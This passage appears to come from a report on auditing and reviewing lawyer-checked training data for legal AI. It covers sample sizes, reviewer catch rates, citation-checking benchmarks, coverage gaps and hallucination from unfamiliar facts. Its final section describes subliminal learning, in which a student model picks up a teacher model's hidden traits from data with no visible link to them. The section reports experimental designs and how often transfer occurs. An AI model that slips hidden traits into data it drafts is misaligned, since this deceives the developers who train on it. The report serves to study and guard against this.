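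If three of the 100 are bad, the best estimate is 3%, but the 95% range runs from roughly 0.6% to 8.5%. If the true share were 8.5%, only 2.5% of such samples would contain three or fewer bad items, and if it were 0.6%, only 2.5% would contain three or more. Three lawyers checked 100 items from the LegalHalBench team's training data under the veto described earlier and marked fewer than 4% as low quality. This is encouraging, but a sample of that size can't distinguish a very clean dataset from one in which one item in 12 is bad.

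| Sample size | Bad items found | Plausible share in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Up to 3.0% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% |
| 300 | 0 | Up to 1.0% |
| 300 | 9 | 1.4% to 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% |

The size of the dataset has little effect on a sample's precision unless the sample is a large part of the dataset. A sample of 100 gives almost the same precision for 5,000 items as for 500,000, so a rule such as "check 10%" produces a sample that is too small for a small dataset and larger than necessary for a very large one.

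LEGIT audited a small sample of a large training set. The team checked and fixed all 300 test problems by hand but used the 24,106 model-generated training problems without correction. To assess the training data, the team inspected 50 random problems and judged 46 answerable, three partly answerable and one unanswerable. It concluded that the quality was reasonable. All four defects came from the source judgments, for example because the published text had important amounts blacked out.

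One unanswerable problem in a sample of 50 is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 10.6%, which would be more than 2,500 problems in the full dataset. If partly answerable problems are included, the interval is about 2% to 19%. The inspection still rules out a mostly broken dataset, which may have been all the team needed to know.

The same 50 problems contained 306 legal issues, and in 5.2% of them a party's claim had no basis in the stated facts. The range around this figure is wider than it would be for 306 independent issues, because issues from the same judgment share a source text and a single run of the model, so their errors tend to occur together. The same is true of messages in one dialogue or questions about one statute. Choosing 300 items at random from the whole dataset therefore gives a more precise estimate than choosing 30 statutes and checking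 ten items on each.

An audit counts only the errors that the auditors notice. If they notice 80%, finding three errors in 100 items suggests there are nearly four. Auditors therefore need more time per item than the original reviewers had, and preferably more expertise. Shi and colleagues sent a random 20% of their cases, about 170, to law professors at two Chinese universities. The design is strong, but the team reports only that the results were positive. If the professors had found no errors, the team could have put the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.7%.

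Removing the bad items from an audit sample does almost nothing to improve the rest of the dataset. The audit is useful if the developer decides in advance what result will send the whole batch back for another review. A strict rule can be expensive because it may send back batches that meet the target. To rule out an error rate above 1%, for example, a developer could require no errors in a sample of 300 items. A batch with a true error rate of 0.44%, the result of two independent reviews in the earlier example, would fail this test about three times in four. Checking 1,000 items and allowing up to four errors gives the same assurance, and that batch would pass slightly more than half the time.

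### Where to spend the reviewers' time

Test sets are usually small and worth reviewing in full, as are small training sets and data on subjects where a mistake could lead to someone losing their home or freedom. Reading all 24,106 problems in LEGIT's training set once would cost roughly $650,000 if a lawyer spent as long on each problem as on each prediction in the scoring exercise.

As a middle option between a full review and a small audit, a developer can concentrate review on risky drafts. Earlier checks already provide some warning signs, such as a citation that the database can't resolve, a gap in a quotation, or different answers from different models. A recent amendment to the statute is also a warning sign. Suppose these signs flag 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts, including 600 of the 1,000 wrong ones. The table compares several plans, again assuming an 80% catch rate and $25 a reading.

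| Plan | Cost | Errors removed | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a random 2,000 | $50,000 | 160 | 8.5% |
| Review the 2,000 risky drafts | $50,000 | 480 | 5.5% |
| Review everything once | $250,000 | 800 | 2.2% |
| Review everything once, then the remaining risky items again | $288,000 | 896 | 1.1% |
| Review everything twice | $480,000 | 960 | 0.44% |

Spending $50,000 on reviewing risky drafts removes three times as many errors as spending it on drafts chosen at random. Using the same warning signs to choose drafts for a second review removes 96 of the 160 errors that a complete second review would remove, for about a sixth of the price. These results assume that the second reviewer is independent and that the warning signs predict errors. If the signs were no better than chance, reviewing the risky drafts would remove the same number of errors as reviewing random ones.

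If lawyers review only the risky drafts, 8,000 drafts containing 400 errors go unread. The developer should also audit a random sample of these, because the warning signs don't pick up their errors. A sample of 200 would contain about ten errors, which would put the error rate in these drafts between roughly 2.4% and 9%. If most of the ten were of one kind, such as deadlines counted from the wrong day, the developer could search the other 7,800 drafts for deadlines and send the ones that contain them to a lawyer.

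## Legal errors that reviewers miss

The calculations in the previous section assumed that reviewers catch 80% of wrong items. Nobody appears to have published a measured figure for lawyers who review legal training data. Studies of legal AI count how often particular tools fail, but Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that they don't measure how likely somebody is to catch the failure. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks, such as law students checking court files and doctors reading draft messages to patients.

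### Errors that survive a database search

A reviewer can catch an invented statute within seconds by searching for it. Searching helps much less when the authority exists but doesn't support the answer, or when the answer leaves something out.

In an American defamation case, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show exactly what the defamatory statement said and where it came from. The decision is real, but Liu and colleagues report that it contains nothing on that point. A reviewer who confirms only that the case exists and concerns defamation will accept the citation. To catch the error, the reviewer has to look for a passage that supports the claim and record its location. The passage must also come from the majority opinion, because a dissent can clearly state a rule that the court rejected.

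Omitted exceptions are harder to see. Suppose a debtor in China asks whether a court can freeze his pension account. "Yes" is correct but incomplete, because the court must leave him enough to live on, and he probably asked because he needs that money. A reviewer would find the exception by reading the rest of the chapter or by searching the law for other provisions on the same kind of property.

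An answer may rely on a case without mentioning that a later decision overruled it. Reviewers can check for this with a citator, a service that lists what later courts did with a case. A drafting model can also wrongly treat a binding case as no longer binding. In Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a practising lawyer describes a model whose output repeatedly stated that a key case was no longer binding because the Supreme Court had agreed to review it. The court had refused to review it. The lawyer corrected the model several times, but it repeated the claim in later sessions.

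A rule from another jurisdiction can look correct in an answer. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* reports that in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half of the cases in a brief either did not exist or were falsely labeled as decisions of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A real decision from another circuit might persuade a judge in the Seventh Circuit but wouldn't bind one. The reviewer should check which court is named on the decision itself and whether the decision binds a court in the item's jurisdiction.

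A draft that treats an unsettled point as settled can pass all of these checks. Take the fictional state of Arden again, where a landlord must send a list of repairs within 14 days. A landlord emails it to an address that the tenant stopped using months ago. One trial court has held that this counts as sending the list, another has held that it doesn't, and no appeal court has decided. The draft says "Yes, the landlord met the deadline" and cites the first decision accurately. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to search for a decision that went the other way or try to write the tenant's best argument. The item should say that the courts disagree.

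A draft's tone is a poor guide to whether a point of law is settled. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian contract law, including a statute amended in 2018, and found that they gave wrong answers with high confidence at rates of up to 31.7%.

Finally, the question may omit a fact that decides the outcome. In one Chinese consultation, a parent who had driven drunk in 2011, before it became a crime on 1 May of that year, asked whether this would affect their child's application to an aviation school. *From Query to Counsel* calls its own system's answer the most accurate of those it compares. That answer cites only the criminal law and concludes that the incident will not affect the application because it was not a crime. But the outcome depends on which school the child is applying to and whether that school considers a parent's administrative penalties. GPT-4o's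 answer, which the paper rates lower, says that the record might matter and points to the schools' admission rules. Reviewers should catch such a gap if they note missing facts before reading the answer, which is the first step of the review described earlier.

### Why reviewers let them through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. It is related to anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a simulation in which people classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. Their first judgements were mostly right, but they reversed most of those that the robot disputed. In another experiment, at the Wharton business school, people deferred less to faulty AI when they received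 feedback after every item and cash for correct answers, but some still deferred to it.

These experiments suggest how to instruct reviewers, although none of the participants were checking law. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who got the first warning checked summaries significantly more often, but the mathematics warning had no significant effect, partly because some students already trusted the model's mathematics. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes probably does little for a lawyer who thinks the drafting model knows tenancy law. A specific instruction, such as "Check the date from which every deadline runs", at least gives the lawyer a definite task.

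Reviewers miss omissions for a different reason. Williams separates errors of commission, which a reviewer can compare with a source, from errors of omission, which leave nothing in the text to compare. Williams thinks a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work the tool was meant to do. That may be slightly too strong, since reading the neighbouring sections takes less time than researching the whole question again.

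Shostak, Wintz and Petkovsek (2026), in *Law or Flaw*, gave undergraduate criminal justice students either an excerpt from a real decision or an AI summary of it, then asked both groups the same questions. Students who had only the summary couldn't answer fully or correctly because it left out too much of the case.

Reviewers working outside their specialty face the same problem even with the full statute available, because they may not know which exception to look for. No experiment in this literature isolates the effect of specialty on how many errors reviewers catch, but specialty has become more important because some newer models cite more obscure cases. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations each, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105. A generalist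 is likely to notice when a draft misdescribes a landmark case, but would have to read an obscure case to notice an error in its description.

Fatigue may also cause reviewers to miss errors, although the direct evidence concerns workload. In a review quoted in a Stetson University guide for lawyers (2026), Romeo and Conti explain that people with too much to do may turn to their manual tasks and neglect the automated system, so they notice its errors later. Data reviewers often have such manual tasks, such as choosing a question type and marking the supporting clause. A tired reviewer can complete every field on the form without thinking hard about the answer.

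Qualified reviewers can miss many legal errors when they work quickly under a heavy workload, as happened at a court in Los Angeles. Its staff check up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, where the creditor can win because the debtor never responds. They spend about four minutes on a case with some 55 pages of documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% needed correcting before judgment. The reviewers had no AI drafts, so deference to AI doesn't explain what they missed. The audit can't separate the effects of fatigue, lack of time and lack of a checklist.

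### Experiments on checking legal work

Worledge and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review debt cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to ten minutes per case. The assistant stated whether a case met each legal requirement and quoted supporting passages from the documents, but the student made the final decision.

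The assisted students were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across requirements, and took about a quarter less time. The table shows how many real defects each group caught, calculated from the published rates. Some defects are counted more than once because several students reviewed the same case.

| Requirement | Defects | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proved and claim brought in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
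| Debtor's address proved | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Balance proved | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Ownership of the debt traced | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |

The students also rejected many sound items. On these five requirements, about two thirds of their rejections were wrong when they worked without AI, and just under half when they worked with it.

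The 75–84% catch rate is close to the 80% assumed earlier, but it measures how often students found defects in creditors' paperwork when they had a list of exactly what to look for. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's own mistakes but accepted some where unassisted students got the answer right. The assistant's quotations made its claims quick to check, which helps most when the answer is a date or an amount. Tracing who owned the debt took more reasoning, and both groups caught only half of those defects, though there were only six, too few to support a firm conclusion. Deciding whether an exception applies to a client's facts is more like tracing ownership than finding a date.

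Other experiments have put lawyers or law students together with AI output without measuring whether they catch its errors:

- Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students AI summaries or highlighting of legal complaints and measured efficiency.
- Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised trial in which about 100 students synthesised sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60%, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.
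- *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) had 75 lawyers and law students rate the correctness and language of documents labelled as human or AI work, which tests the effect of the label.

In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), seven law faculty members graded 189 AI-written exam answers, with each member grading one subject. A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent in those answers and found 676 false ones. Two thirds of all mentions of precedents were false. The graders had pointed out invented sources only seven times in their comments.

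This doesn't mean that graders caught only 1% of the false citations, because comments were optional, 85 answers had none, and a grader who had already decided to fail an answer had no reason to list its false citations. Some comments also noted missing or incorrect statutes without calling them invented. The models were also older, and o3 produced 539 of the false mentions. The comparison still suggests that expert grades and comments can't replace a separate check of every citation. A developer who asks lawyers to score whole answers can't assume that they looked up the authorities.

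The only figure for how many planted errors professionals catch in AI drafts comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues (2025) had physicians review AI-drafted messages to patients. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did about equally badly on omissions and objective mistakes. This counts somewhat against the idea that omissions are especially hard for people to spot. Perhaps doctors know what a message to a patient should contain, so they notice a gap as readily as a mistake. A lawyer reviewing a draft about an unfamiliar statute may not know what the draft should contain.

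Messages to patients differ too much from legal answers for the medical figure to be used in a legal budget, but the figure is a reason not to take 80% for granted. If 10% of drafts were wrong and lawyers caught 30% of those, about 7% of the reviewed items would still be wrong.

### The LawBench correction

Legal data that developers already use can contain many errors. LawBench, a widely used Chinese test of legal knowledge, includes 500 questions from consultation websites, with answers that serve as the standard for scoring models. In a correction project, *From Query to Counsel* found legal or factual errors in 340 of those answers, or 68%.

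The correction had three stages. A language model flagged possible inaccuracies and suggested revisions. Legal professionals then went through these line by line. Finally, the team regenerated the faulty answers with what the paper calls "expert-reviewed LLMs", a phrase it doesn't explain. It gives eight examples, including these:

| Question about | Fault in the original answer | Correction |
|---|---|---|
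| Property management | Said that every owner must sign the service contract | A contract that the owners' committee lawfully signs binds all owners |
| Damage by a subtenant | Left out the tenant's liability for what the subtenant did | The tenant is liable for the damage |
| Medical insurance | Used outdated or inaccurate provisions and ignored local retirement rules | Explains when retired people no longer have to pay, with regional rules on contributions |
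| Stopping a cheque | Never said whether the person who wrote it could stop payment | Sets out the conditions for doing so |

In seven of the eight examples, the original answer left out something important, such as a governing rule or a response to the actual question. The team chose the examples as representative and didn't count the types of error, so this is weak evidence of how common omissions are. It does fit the idea that omissions go unnoticed, since many researchers had used these answers before anyone corrected them.

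The original answers came from consultation websites, so the 68% does not measure how often AI drafts are wrong. It is also unclear whether the professionals read the answers that the model did not flag. If they didn't, the other 160 still contain errors that the model missed.

Members of the research team did all the reviewing, under a supervisor with a bachelor's degree in law. A model wrote the corrected answers, so scoring responses by how closely their wording matches those answers may now favour systems that write in the same style. A second group of lawyers could resolve some of these doubts by checking a sample of both the changed and the unchanged answers.

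### How far software can help with citations

Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether models can find errors that people overlook. The test by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, contains 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, about a quarter of which are wrong. Besides GPT-5, they tested Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.8.

| System | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right |
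|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search tools | 62.8% | 76.1% |

GPT-5 with search tools finds more of the errors, while the Claude system wastes less of a lawyer's time. As with the model filters described earlier, the choice depends on whether the developer can discard flagged items without much loss. More than a third of GPT-5's misses occurred because it reached its 30-step limit before checking the citation.

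The share of correct flags would probably be lower in ordinary data, where fewer citations are wrong. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong citations and also flags 10% of the correct ones. Among 1,000 citations of which 250 are wrong, it raises 275 flags, and 73% of those flags are correct. If only 50 are wrong, it raises 135 flags, and 30% are correct. A reviewer who finds that most flags are false may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

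*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested whether models catch the first error in this section, a real decision cited for a claim it doesn't support. Seven models were given complete decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 short claims about them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 97% of the claims correctly. The seven models together accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't mention. Among the contradicted claims, they did worst on those that swapped the majority's view with a dissent's.

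Some of these failures would hardly matter to a lawyer. One decision upheld a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, and the claim described the offence as leaving the scene of an accident with personal injury. Most models accepted the claim. The description is accurate, but the benchmark counts accepting it as an error because the decision never uses those words. In training data, the claim would be harmless if the statute were cited too. Accepting a claim that is true in general is dangerous, however, when the court did not decide it, because the trained model then learns to attribute familiar rules to cases that did not decide them.

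Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. A simple majority vote would have been right on 95.3% of claims, slightly below the best single model, because at least four models were wrong on 158. Disagreement between the models is more useful as a warning sign, as in the plans for risky drafts in the previous section.

Omissions are harder for software to detect. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and the seven that no system found were all omissions. The clinical study *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tried five kinds of remedy for missed omissions, including rewording the prompt and taking several votes. None made the model judges reliable enough to use on individual notes.

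A developer can partly avoid the problem by listing the specific points an answer should cover. It is much easier to check whether an answer mentions the rule on forwarding addresses, for example, than to check whether anything is missing. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal AI agents, uses a checklist for every question. A model writes the list from a verified answer and links each entry to a type of error, such as an ignored exception or a dropped fact. Legal experts then correct the list.

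New training items have no verified answer to start from, but a program could build a rougher list from the statute. The list would include the definitions of terms in the cited section and every other provision that refers to that section. The lawyer would mark each entry as relevant or irrelevant before reading the draft. The lawyer would still have to search for exceptions in other acts and in court decisions, because the list wouldn't include them.

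Reviewers who use an AI research tool for that search need to read what it finds. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in leading legal research tools, even though the tools retrieve real documents.

### What court filings show about professional sign-off

Lawyers who sign a court document are responsible for its contents, and courts can punish them for false citations, but lawyers keep citing invented cases. Scientific American describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned in April 2026. After learning that he had cited a made-up precedent, he promised not to do it again, then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still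 filed invented citations.

Senior lawyers and courts can miss invented cases too. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) mentions a senior King's Counsel in Australia who apologised for citing nonexistent judgments in a murder case. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes invented cases that neither the lawyer who filed them nor the trial court noticed. The court relied on them in an order that an appeal court later set aside.

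A reviewer who checks only citations can also miss invented documents. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* gives a lawyer's first-hand account of a brief that cited real cases correctly but referred to an attorney's declaration that did not exist. The equivalent error in a training item is an answer that relies on a lease or letter that is not in the question.

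These cases show that a professional can sign work that nobody checked properly. They don't provide an error rate for paid data review, and neither does the count of more than 2,000 court decisions mentioned earlier. That count includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked and corrected before filing, or how many false citations courts have missed, so the count can't be turned into a rate.

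The lawyers in these cases are not representative. A sample of 114 cases published by Stanford CIS overwhelmingly involved solo practitioners and small firms. Many lawyers may also never have opened the cases they cited. If so, the filings show how often people skip a review rather than how often they miss an error during one.

Paid reviewers could have a higher or lower error rate than lawyers who file in court. Checking is their whole job, and they may have more time for it than a lawyer with a filing deadline. But they don't face a judge's sanctions, and no opponent reads their work looking for mistakes. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, the other side's lawyer discovered that six cases in the opening brief did not exist.

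## Problems that cannot be seen by reading one item at a time

Even if lawyers caught every error described in the previous section, the dataset could still be poor training data. A reviewer who reads one good question about a deposit can't tell that 900 others cover the same topic, or that the model's earlier training data never included the statute in the answer. To find such faults, a developer has to compare the items with one another, with users' questions and with what the model could do before training on them.

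### Missing areas of law

A drafted dataset tends to take its proportions from its sources. If the drafting model writes ten questions for every section of an act, a topic with 30 sections gets 300 questions, even if hardly anyone asks about it. Review can skew the proportions further. If reviewers keep 90% of the drafts on deposits but only 45% of those on eviction, where more depends on the facts, a dataset that began with equal numbers ends up with twice as many items on deposits as on eviction, even if every rejection was right.

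To check coverage, the developer labels each accepted item by topic and compares the totals with the topics in a sample of questions from the people who will use the model. The table shows this comparison for an invented dataset of 2,000 items on tenancy law in Arden, the fictional state from the earlier examples.

| Topic | Share of clients' questions | Items | Share of items | Items that ask for a fact or decline |
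|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 28% | 200 | 10% | 2 |
| Repairs | 25% | 420 | 21% | 22 |
| Deposits | 22% | 900 | 45% | 60 |
| Rent increases | 18% | 460 | 23% | 31 |
| Subletting | 7% | 20 | 1% | 0 |

Eviction is the most obvious gap, since it accounts for 28% of clients' questions and a wrong answer can lead to somebody losing their home. The developer doesn't need to match every percentage, though. If the act has a dozen rules on subletting, 20 items are too few to teach them, even if clients rarely ask about it.

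Reviewers also need to count outcomes. If the landlord wins in 85% of the items about deposits, the model can do well in training by favouring landlords, without learning the rule that decides each case. A lawyer reading those items one at a time would see only correct answers. Adding items in which one changed fact reverses the result makes favouring landlords less effective.

### Too few examples of asking or declining

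The last column of the table shows that only two of the 200 eviction items ask the client for a missing fact or decline to answer, so 99% of the eviction examples teach the model to answer at once. Each of those answers may be correct on the facts given, but real clients often leave out the date on the notice or the type of tenancy.

The developer can count such items by topic and make more by removing a decisive fact from complete questions, as Xu and colleagues did in their Canadian dataset. Keeping both versions helps because the missing fact is then the only difference between them. If every incomplete question is about eviction and every complete one is about deposits, the model may learn to ask for more facts whenever the word "eviction" appears.

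### Near-duplicates and overlap with the test

A drafting model that writes 900 questions about deposits will repeat itself. Forty items may share the same facts, with different names and dates, and all test the 14-day deadline. These items make the dataset look larger than it is and give that rule 40 times the weight of a rule with a single item. If the reviewers have misunderstood the deadline, the same mistake also appears 40 times in the training data.

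Reviewers can catch near-repeats within one document, as the *Legal-DC* reviewers did, but they would not notice the same question repeated under a related regulation. Software can search the whole dataset for repeats. It can count shared runs of words to find stories with only the names changed, and compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find paraphrases.

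A developer shouldn't automatically delete every close match. Two questions whose facts differ by one day may rightly have opposite answers, and such pairs are among the most useful items in the dataset. If the facts are the same and the answers differ, one answer is probably wrong, so searching for duplicates also finds errors that reviewers missed when they approved the two items separately.

Near-duplicates can also inflate test scores when the developer sets aside part of the dataset for testing. A random split can put 36 of the deposit stories in the training set and four in the test set. The model may then score well on those four because it was trained on nearly the same story. A safer method is to group items by source case or duplicate cluster first, then assign each whole group to one set.

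Public test sets need a similar check. *Legal-R1*, described earlier, checks the source texts for overlap before drafting, but a drafting model may have been trained on a public test and reproduce a question from it. After drafting, the developer can find the closest training items for each test question and have a lawyer read the closest pairs. The two items in a pair can share a legal rule, since the model is supposed to learn it, but not the facts and the question. Comparing the model's scores on test questions with and without a close match gives an idea of how much the overlap affects them.

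### One drafting style

Lawyers correct legal errors in a draft but usually leave its style alone. If one model wrote all the drafts, the model trained on them learns that style too, which can affect more than the trained model's tone.

*InstructReplay* (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9,600 factual questions with short answers, drawn from two domains. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After training, the models tended to answer other requests in a sentence too. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, the share of responses from which software couldn't extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%.

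A familiar style can also make worse content harder to notice. In *PetQA* (2026), a test of veterinary questions, fine-tuning made the text answers of all 14 models more similar to the reference answers. But the answers became less factually accurate for 11 of the models and less helpful for all 14. In 100 responses examined more closely, all from one model, the answers had become shorter, more generic and more cautious.

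Neither result comes from legal data, but the same risk applies there because many legal datasets also have short answers in a fixed format. The developer can check the spread of answer lengths, count the most common opening phrases, and compare both with what the model wrote before training. If half the answers open with "Under section", some need rewriting. Using several drafting models also helps, unless the developer gives them all the same template.

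### Correct facts that the model does not know

An item can be correct, well written and on a neglected topic, and still do harm because its facts are new to the model. The model learned most of its facts during its original training on general text. If it is then fine-tuned to produce a section number it has no basis for, it may learn to state section numbers whether or not it has a basis for them.

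In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They first asked Google's PaLM 2-S model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was correct. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

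The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the team stopped training when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had memorised them, and it had become worse at recalling other facts. The relation was close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u$$

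Accuracy is the percentage of new questions the model answers correctly. The variable $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has learned a training set made up only of known facts would score about 44.2%. If a tenth of those facts were replaced with unknown ones, and the model learned those too, it would score about 42.6%.

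When the training set held only facts the model did not know, accuracy on questions it had answered reliably before fine-tuning was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. The training answers were all true, so checking them against a source would not have revealed the problem.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) helps explain this. When a question is beyond a model's knowledge, its wrong answers tend to resemble the training answers to unfamiliar questions. If those training answers were confident and specific, the model's invented answers tend to be too. If the developer replaces them with "I don't know", the model gives that answer more often. The examples of declining to answer in a legal dataset should therefore include questions the model can't answer, as well as questions that are missing a fact.

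Later experiments show that how unfamiliar facts are distributed in the training data matters as well as how many there are. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study, so that they could control what a small model knew. When every training fact of one type was new, for example every university, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Accuracy on unrelated real-world questions fell too. A small number of new facts lowered accuracy more when they were the only facts of their type than when they were mixed with familiar ones. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the lost accuracy.

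New facts seem to interfere most with similar old ones. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model taught that an invented city, "Bergadena", was in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same fact about a place labelled "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect. Sections of law have similar names and numbers, so the same interference may affect them, but the experiment did not test this.

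There is little evidence from law. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) gives a decision based on a hallucinated statute as an example of possible harm, but did not measure it. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned three models on legal data and tested them on common misconceptions. One gained about two percentage points and the other two lost less than two. These results suggest that legal fine-tuning does not always make a model much less truthful, but they provide little evidence about invented statutes. Outside law, the effect of unfamiliar facts is well established. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists controlled studies that found it in short answers, in longer texts and in individual claims within general training data.

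Before training, a developer can run a simpler version of Gekhman and colleagues' check by asking the model each question several times, without showing it the statute, and recording whether it ever names the right provision. Removing every unfamiliar item would be a poor response, because developers often build the dataset to teach new law. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) also found that most ways of training for factual accuracy, including filtering the data, made answers less detailed and models more likely to decline to answer. Gekhman and colleagues got better results by training on facts their model sometimes recalled than on facts it always recalled.

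For unfamiliar law, a better option is to put the provision in the prompt during training, so that the model learns to apply a text instead of reciting one it doesn't know. Gekhman's and Dang's experiments both used questions without a source text, so the risk is probably smaller for items that include one. Stopping training early is a sensible precaution either way.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

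In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a "student" model trained on data from a "teacher" model can pick up the teacher's traits, even when the data has no visible connection to them. They called this subliminal learning. When a general model drafts training data for a legal model, the general model is the teacher and the legal model is the student.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the design:

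1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love an animal, such as owls.
2. They give it a few numbers and ask it to continue the list.
3. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune the student, which starts out as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favorite animal, although the lists it was trained on contain only numbers, and how often it does so depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when they adjusted all its parameters, and 87% of the time when they trained only a very small add-on, which is a popular way to save money. With 500,000 different lists, both methods passed on the preference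 strongly. The same data can therefore be nearly harmless in one training run but not in another, and a reviewer could not tell which by reading it.

The main limit is that teacher and student usually need to be closely related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the relationship between teacher and student, using small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

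| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between unrelated models is therefore possible, but was usually small. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general use of language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models.

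*Beyond Owls* (2026) tested training on answers to ordinary instructions, which are closer to a legal drafting model's training data than lists of numbers are. The teacher model had learned to count letters with 97.6% accuracy, and it then answered instructions unrelated to that skill. A student built on the same model became better at counting letters after training on those answers, though it stayed far below the teacher. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

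So when one company's model drafts data for another's, hidden transfer of this kind is probably weak. DeliLaw, for example, used drafts from OpenAI's models to train ChatGLM2-6B. But many companies build on the same openly available models, so the developer should check which base model the drafting model and the trained model each started from. If a company uses an open model to draft items and then fine-tunes the same model on them, the conditions closely match those in the experiments. None of these experiments used legal data or had people rewrite the teacher's output, so we don't know how much a lawyer's edits would reduce the transfer.

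There are two exceptions for unrelated models. One is when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models with this method. A developer that buys drafts from another company normally gets only the text.

The other exception is more relevant to law, because the trait can be present in the meaning of the text. Feng and colleagues discuss experiments in which a teacher model that favoured a country, such as the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country, but unrelated models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the preference. Later work traced this to faint hints in the wording, which people and language models could often identify.

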